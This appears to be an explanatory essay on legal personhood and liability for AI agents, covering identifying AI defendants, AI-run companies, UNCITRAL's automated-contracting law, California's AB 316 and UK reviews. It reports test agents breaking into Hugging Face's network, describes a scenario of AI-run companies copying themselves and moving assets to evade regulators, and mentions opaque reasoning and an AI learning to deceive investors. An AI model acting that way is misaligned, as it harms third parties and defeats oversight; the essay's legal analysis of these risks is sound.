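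Solvency rules can fail to address the same problem. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, a 99.5 percent standard. If the developer cut the chance of the shared failure to 0.2 percent, the failure would be too rare to affect capital requirements. Cutting it again to 0.1 percent would prevent another 100,000 dollars of expected harm a year but would not lower any company's requirement. Zucca finds that such rules can provide almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

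These problems don't make legal status for AI systems unworkable in principle. Zucca thinks limited liability could be compatible with proper care if courts combined the liability of entities under common control, and if developers were liable for defects in their models and held enough capital to pay. But under such rules the money would come mainly from the owner and the developer, who are already legal persons that a victim can sue.

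### Which copy is the defendant?

Salib and Goldstein's claim that property would make punishment effective assumes that a court can find the AI system that did wrong. They take up this difficulty in *How to Count AIs*, written with Yonathan Arbel. In the paper's example, a householder in 2030 lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The records show that one AI agent approved the connection, but nobody can say whose agent it was, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

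It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one offender or 18. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks a court would face. "Thin" identification links an AI system's actions to a human who could have controlled it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on something that will change its behaviour in response. Fining the wrong AI system would deter nobody, just as fining a burglar's neighbour would not deter the burglar.

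Each candidate for the role of defendant has a drawback:

| Possible defendant | What a court could do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | Have it deleted | It may have finished already, and other copies may have the same goals |
| The underlying model | Order its developer to withdraw it | Every other customer loses it too, and published copies remain in use |
| The account or wallet that the agent uses | Seize the money | The agent or its owner can open another |
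| A company that the agent runs | Fine or dissolve it | The agent or its owner can register another |

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test broke into the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents joined the attack. To punish the agents, a court would have to decide whether they were 700 offenders, one, or something in between, and what any of them stood to lose. It would not have to count them to hold OpenAI to account, because the company was running them all.

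Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", whose human owners would provide thin identification. For thick identification, they rely on every AI system's need for money and computing power, whatever its goals. An AI manager whose company held these resources would be careful about which other AI systems it allowed to use them, because one with different goals might spend them or expose the company to fines. Companies that chose badly would run out of money. Over time the surviving companies should behave like single agents with steady goals, and a fine would affect all the AI systems inside them.

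This approach avoids counting copies and resembles how the law treats a company with thousands of employees. But it takes time to work, and the incentive is weak for an agent that exists for 20 minutes to fix an internet connection. The human owners also complicate Salib and Goldstein's argument about trade. If the owners can withdraw the company's money whenever they like, the AI systems have little more security than the model whose wallet the chief executive could empty, but preventing such withdrawals gives the owners less control over what the company does.

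### *The Rights Monster*

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) opposes AI personhood. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Much of the paper argues that today's AI systems lack the kind of consciousness that would earn them human rights. The rest opposes giving them the kind of status that companies have, arguing that almost any right would start a slide towards human disempowerment.

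Hoel (2026) writes in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that rights exist to give their holders freedom from control, so granting them to AI necessarily means losing some control over it. If AI systems had the vote, they could copy themselves and outvote all humans. Hoel also expects some systems to use whatever rights they receive to gain more, since they can argue for themselves and people readily see them as human.

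The voting example is a good reason not to give AI systems the vote, but it has little bearing on whether they should have a right to own a bank account. Salib and Goldstein want contract and property rights without political ones, and companies have held such rights for centuries without voting in public elections. The claim that AI systems would keep gaining rights is harder to dismiss, because American companies began with mainly commercial powers and later won constitutional rights in the courts, including a right to spend money on elections. Hoel points out that an AI system running a company could use that right too.

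Hoel and Aguirre think companies run by AI, which they call "machine corporations", look "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery". *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes their scenario, in which thousands of these companies are registered in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves assets to its other companies and forms new ones to hold them. A court can only fine or dissolve each company, whereas a human-run rival also has to consider that somebody could go to prison.

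*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that responsibility in existing companies ultimately remains tied to identifiable people, such as the officers who take part in their decisions. Without such people, prosecutors would also have trouble proving intent. They would have to look for it in the software's reasoning logs, which Hoel and Aguirre say could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that people cannot easily read.

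The scenario depends on banks, customers and courts continuing to deal with the group while regulators pursue it, and the Marshall Islands could close its register to the group. But a version with ten companies needs no new law, since the New York taxi owner set one up in the 1960s. Markovic reports that a draft Delaware bill that would let AI agents manage companies has passed a legislative subcommittee. Hoel and Aguirre describe the proposed company as having a single member, so somebody would presumably still own it.

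In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) respond to the general fear of losing control as expressed by Harari, Suleyman and others, not to Hoel and Aguirre's paper. They argue that the problem is already solved for companies, because a state that creates a company can dissolve it. Only an AI system that the law recognised as a natural person, like a human being, would raise a real conflict between its right to exist and people's right to safety. Even then, they think, US law would allow the authorities to suspend the system and store a complete copy to restart later. The law already permits quarantine and detention before trial, which restrict a person's freedom without ending their life.

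Alexander and Simon do not propose rights for today's systems. They argue convincingly that a right to exist need not rule out an off-switch. Their answer on companies is weaker, because dissolving a company does not switch off the software that ran it. If the software has already moved its money to another company, the state closes an empty one, which is what Hoel and Aguirre's scenario depends on.

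They also argue that a system with rights may be easier to switch off because it has less reason to resist, a view close to Salib and Goldstein's. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the worry that AI systems would use contracts to gain power, but argue that wherever economic rights changed a system's behaviour, the expected effect would be beneficial. The difficulty for both sides is that wealth makes an AI system easier to deter but also more dangerous. A system with 10 billion dollars has far more to lose than one with 1,000 dollars, but it can also hire lawyers, buy computing power and fund election campaigns.

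### A human being in control

Besides registers and rules on readable reasoning, Hoel and Aguirre mainly propose a legal requirement of natural-person control. Every company formed or operating in a jurisdiction would need at least one identifiable human who really controlled it and was responsible for what it did. This is broader than Wyoming's test for decentralised organisations because it would cover every company, including foreign ones. It would rule out companies with no people, but Ana could still let her agent place every order as long as she could stop it and answered for the result.

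They admit they have not settled how far a government could impose the rule on companies formed elsewhere, or how to stop people from taking money to act as the responsible human. Paying a stand-in would cost little compared with the profits of a large business. Requiring real control makes the rule harder to evade than requiring a name on a form, but a court would usually check for that control only after something had gone wrong.

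Suppose the company in the earlier example, which has 1 million dollars, must have a human controller who is personally liable for the harm and whose house and savings are worth 500,000 dollars. The precaution would then save the company and the controller a total of 12,000 dollars a year, still far less than the 60,000 it costs. It would be worth its cost only if the controller considered prison as bad as losing another 6 million dollars and expected to go there whenever the accident happened. Many people might well see prison that way, but a controller who had only been careless would seldom face it.

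## How can AI agents be governed where they are not legal persons?

A government can control AI agents without making them legal persons by holding an existing person responsible for what an agent does. A United Nations model law does this for contracts, and a California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who built or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Both laws work only if there is still a person to sue. Legal scholars and AI researchers have proposed registers, certificates and digital addresses for agents, and some of these would work even when there is no one to sue.

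Ana's business is a hard test for all of these tools. Suppose Ana closes her LLC in March, pays its debts and takes a job abroad, but forgets about the purchasing agent. The agent runs a freely available model on a rented server and pays the rent from a cryptocurrency wallet, so nothing shuts it down and it keeps buying and reselling coffee machines. In September it orders another $50,000 worth from the wholesaler, but the wallet holds only $12,000 when the invoice is due.

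The wholesaler cannot sue the company, which no longer exists. Ana was not liable for the company's debts merely because she owned it, and this debt arose six months after the company closed. Somebody may still own the software. In England, for example, whatever a company owns when it ceases to exist passes to the Crown, which can disclaim it. But owning the software does not by itself make anyone a party to the contracts it later forms.

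### Whose contract is it?

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting on 11 July 2024, and that December the General Assembly recommended that all countries consider it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but more than 90 countries had already enacted UNCITRAL's earlier model law on electronic commerce.

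The new law covers any computer system that can act without a human being having to review or intervene, whether or not its behaviour is predictable. Article 7 settles whose act it was:

1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, they follow it.
2. Otherwise, the act belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. A surprising outcome is not enough to prevent attribution.

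This is clearer than Delaware's statute, under which the wholesaler has to show that an order "was the act of" Ana. The user does not need to know about the particular order. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The drafters avoided the word "decision" in one article because it might imply that a system had a will of its own.

When several firms share control, a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the act. The guide's list of relevant facts includes who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the type of contract and the parties' usual dealings. The model law does not cover the relationship between users and the firms that supply their systems. If Ana's company were still open and its agent over-ordered because of a flaw in the model, the company would owe the wholesaler, who would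 have to pursue only that company. Ana's company would then bear the loss unless it recovered the money from the developer in a separate claim.

Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party cannot rely on an agent's act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Suppose the agent ordered 500 machines when Ana wanted 50. A wholesaler that had sold her company 50 a month for two years should probably have asked before shipping, but one selling to her company for the first time would have had less reason to. Ana would also have to show that she could not reasonably have expected the error, which will become harder as people learn how often AI agents make them.

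Since the parties' own procedure takes priority, much will depend on what businesses write into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms that build on the model law. The May version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved. The institute adopted rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025.

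Article 7 works for the forgotten agent only if somebody is still using it. Ana's company no longer exists, so it cannot be the user. If Ana kept the login and the profits reach her bank account, a court could easily find that she is the user. If the profits stay in the wallet and nobody has logged in since March, the agent may have no user, and the model law has no other rule for that case. The wholesaler might at least recover any unsold machines by arguing that nobody ever bought them from it.

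### California's ban on blaming the machine

Under article 10 of the model law, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking a legal rule. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies a similar principle to lawsuits over harm. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The rule would have barred Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

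The statute covers the company that trained a model, the firm that adapted it and the business that used it. Each can still present evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity, so a jury might divide responsibility among the three firms, but it could not assign a share to the software.

The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 316. TechNet also testified against Ohio's much broader bill. California's federation of labour unions supported AB 316, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

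The law does not make anyone liable who was not liable before. Jonas, whom the care robot scalded, would still have to show that its maker was careless or that the robot was defective. The maker could not argue that the robot had taught itself to rush. But the law preserves defences based on causation and foreseeability, so the maker could argue that nobody could have foreseen a robot learning to rush. The two arguments are hard to tell apart, and if courts accept the second wherever defendants used to make the first, the law will have changed little.

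California's rule matters in the case of the forgotten agent because some possible defendants still exist. Neither the model's developer nor a firm that had modified it could blame the agent. But neither agreed to buy coffee machines, and publishing a model that a customer later forgot about is not obviously careless. The wholesaler might have a stronger claim against Ana, who left a program running with money and no supervision. Even so, courts are reluctant to award compensation in negligence for a purely financial loss such as an unpaid invoice.

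### The UK Law Commission and legal personality

The Law Commission is an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. *AI and the Law*, a July 2025 paper by its staff, examines whether autonomous systems could cause harm for which nobody is liable.

The staff were fairly sceptical of the argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In one example, a cleaning robot injures an infant for unknown reasons, although its makers tested it thoroughly. English law does not require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen, and anyone can foresee that a machine moving around an infant might hurt it. With AI, they wrote, "unexpected outcomes are expected". The family could still lose, because everyone involved may have taken reasonable care.

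Such a claim is harder when several parties share control of the system. The staff describe a healthcare provider whose diagnostic tool relies on one firm's general model, another firm's adaptation of it, a specialist's help with the data and a fourth firm's software. The provider owes its patients a duty of care, but it may have used the tool exactly as intended. The data specialist may have greatly influenced the tool but is far removed from the patients, and it is unclear whether the specialist owes them a duty.

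Criminal law has a further problem, because many offences depend on what somebody knew. Suppose a company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns to make false statements because they sell better. If no employee reads the messages, prosecutors may struggle to prove that the company knew about them or was reckless. UNCITRAL ran into the same difficulty with contracts. Its working group considered inferring a user's state of mind from how the system was designed and deployed, but left the question to judges.

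The staff closed by discussing the "perhaps radical" option of legal personality for some AI systems. They did not recommend it, and doubted that any existing system was advanced enough. They noted that English companies get limited liability only by registering, naming their directors and the people who control them, and filing accounts. They thought AI persons with owners would probably need to meet similar requirements. AI persons without owners would need their own form of identification, like people's national insurance numbers.

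There is no sign that the commission has pursued the idea. According to the Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026), it has accepted a request for work on "Civil Liability and AI", but none of the 20 projects listed is about AI personality. In October 2026 it opened a consultation on the rules for defective products. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists proposals to treat AI systems as products even when a customer downloads them, and to let claimants sue online marketplaces and firms that handle sellers' orders. Courts could also presume a defect where the evidence was exceptionally difficult. These changes would help injured consumers but not unpaid wholesalers. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027.

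The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is a group of judges and lawyers that issues non-binding statements on English law and technology. In July 2026 it concluded that English law was flexible enough to deal with harm from AI, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, but nobody is liable in that way for an AI system, because it cannot owe duties. The Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* adds that an employer may still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

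The taskforce's analysis could also help some patients in the Law Commission's example. A hospital trust cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe, so it could be liable for a fault in an outside firm's diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable step. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Patients would not have to work out which firm made the mistake, but this depends on the special duty that hospitals owe them. The wholesaler has no such relationship with anyone behind the forgotten agent.

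### Registers, certificates and addresses

Three groups of scholars have proposed ways to identify AI systems so that the law can deal with them more directly. They disagree about whether an AI system should become a legal person.

| | Legal identity | A-corp | Separate capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed by | Alexander and colleagues | Arbel and colleagues | Leibo and colleagues |
| Who registers | A civil registrar, as for a birth | Human owners, who form a company | A trusted authority, or nobody if the agent uses a cryptographic address |
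| What the record contains | For human beings, name, sex, and place and date of birth; AI would need an equivalent | The company, its owners and a digital certificate | A lasting address for the agent, with its rights and duties |
| Who pays for harm | Presumably the AI system | The company, and owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm | The agent, from its operating funds |
| Likely evasion | One registered system makes many copies | Stand-in owners, or trading without the certificate | Moving the money to a new address |

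Alexander and colleagues use "legal identity" as the United Nations does, to mean the recognition of a human being as a person. This is the fullest kind of legal personhood, not a lighter alternative to it. It begins when an official registers a birth and ends with a death certificate. Under international law and the laws of most countries, it automatically brings basic rights, including life, due process and freedom from slavery. A government that only gave AI agents registration numbers, as it does cars, would not be giving them legal identity in this sense.

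They consider personhood only for future systems that are advanced enough and distinct enough from one another. They are concerned with coherence, meaning that the law should make sense as a whole. The law normally traces harm by an object to a person, such as a manufacturer or an animal's owner, or else treats it as an act of God. They expect this to produce contradictions when people want to marry companion robots, leave them an inheritance or emancipate them. These questions are serious for companion robots but don't arise for a program that buys coffee machines. Legal identity would let the wholesaler sue the forgotten agent for its $12,000, but it would also make it harder for anybody to switch the agent off.

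Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person run by AI systems that are not legal persons themselves. The human owner gives the company's certificate to an AI manager, which can pass on limited permissions to other AI systems, such as spending up to $1,000. Arbel and colleagues think IDs for AI systems, which Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, could link an agent to a human but could not identify the AI system that a penalty ought to affect.

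If Ana's agent had traded through an A-corp, Ana would have been on record as its owner. Closing the A-corp would presumably have cancelled its certificate, and the wholesaler could have checked this in seconds before shipping. If Ana had left the A-corp open by mistake, the wholesaler could have sued it for the $12,000 and asked whether Ana should have supervised it. But the system protects only suppliers who check certificates, because an order without one would not bind the company. A supplier who accepted such an order would be no better off than the wholesaler is now.

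Leibo and colleagues proposed separating the parts of personhood, with ownerless agents in mind. They borrow the idea from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities sharing resources can split ownership into parts. An AI system's role determines which parts of personhood it needs. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that has relied for decades on an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages. The family might want people to have duties to protect the AI, like those they owe to the Whanganui River in New Zealand. A trading agent needs only duties of its own and a way for courts to enforce them.

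It therefore needs an address. This might be an entry with a trusted authority or a cryptographic address that no authority issues. Leibo and colleagues stress that the address must still work when nobody can find a responsible human owner. A court could then seize the $12,000, which would cover less than a quarter of the invoice.

Seizing the money could still be difficult. A court cannot move cryptocurrency without the wallet's key. It can order the company that rents out the server to shut the agent down, and some issuers of digital dollars can freeze the coins. If the wallet holds bitcoin and the server is in a country that ignores the order, the wholesaler will probably get nothing.

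Legislators could instead try to stop the agent before it runs up debts. They could require every trading agent to be registered to a company or a living person, and let the registration lapse when the company closes. If server companies had also been required to cut off agents whose registration had lapsed, Ana's agent would have stopped in March. An agent on a home computer, or on a server in a country without such a rule, could keep running.

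### Agents that follow the law themselves

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to design AI systems that follow the law. One approach is for an agent to obey the rules that would apply to a human in its place, whether or not they apply to the agent. For instance, it would not make fraudulent claims to sell a product. This does not require making the agent a legal person, and Kolt and colleagues do not see it as a substitute for regulating the people behind the agent.

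The risks covered by New York's and California's laws on the most advanced AI models include a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Developers would have to decide which country's law an agent should follow when, for example, it runs on a server in Ireland for a company in Delaware and sells to a customer in Brazil. They would also have to choose how the agent should interpret unclear rules and how reliably it must comply.

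An agent built this way might still behave properly after everyone responsible for it had gone. An employee who kept ordering goods for a company that no longer existed could be personally liable to the supplier, so an agent that followed the same rules would stop ordering once it learned that Ana's company had closed. But it would have to find out about the closure and keep up with changes in the law, for which Kolt and colleagues suggest regularly updated legal databases. If Ana's company had maintained the agent's database, the updates would have ended in March. Current systems also do not follow instructions reliably enough for a supplier to depend on an agent to behave this way.

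### What a state with a personhood ban could adopt

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee could adopt most of these tools without changing their laws on AI personhood. UNCITRAL's attribution rule fits those laws because it treats the agent as a tool, and California's rule on defences fits them because it leaves only people and companies to answer for the harm. Registering an agent does not make it a legal person, just as registering a car does not make the car one.

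A state could also require developers to build agents that follow the law. Kolt and colleagues mention the possibility of changing the law so that its duties bind the AI system itself. That would be riskier in Utah, where imposing a single duty on an AI system might violate the state's ban on AI personhood if the ban is read broadly.

The A-corp should be lawful in principle, because the legal person would be the company, which humans would own. Idaho's ban expressly protects only older kinds of entity, so its legislature could remove any doubt by declaring in the A-corp statute that the ban does not apply.

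A state could also take the forgotten agent's money without making the agent a legal person. Courts can already take control of goods whose owners are unknown, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), which Alexander and colleagues cite. A state could pass a similar law for unclaimed wallets and let a judge order the server company to switch the agent off. Letting the agent own the wallet or owe the debt would be more legally doubtful in Utah.

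Full legal identity for an AI system would clearly conflict with the bans in Idaho and Utah. It would not conflict with the definitions in North Dakota and Tennessee if a specific statute granted it. The wholesaler would gain little from it, because once a court had paid over the $12,000, a judgment against the agent for the other $38,000 would be worthless.
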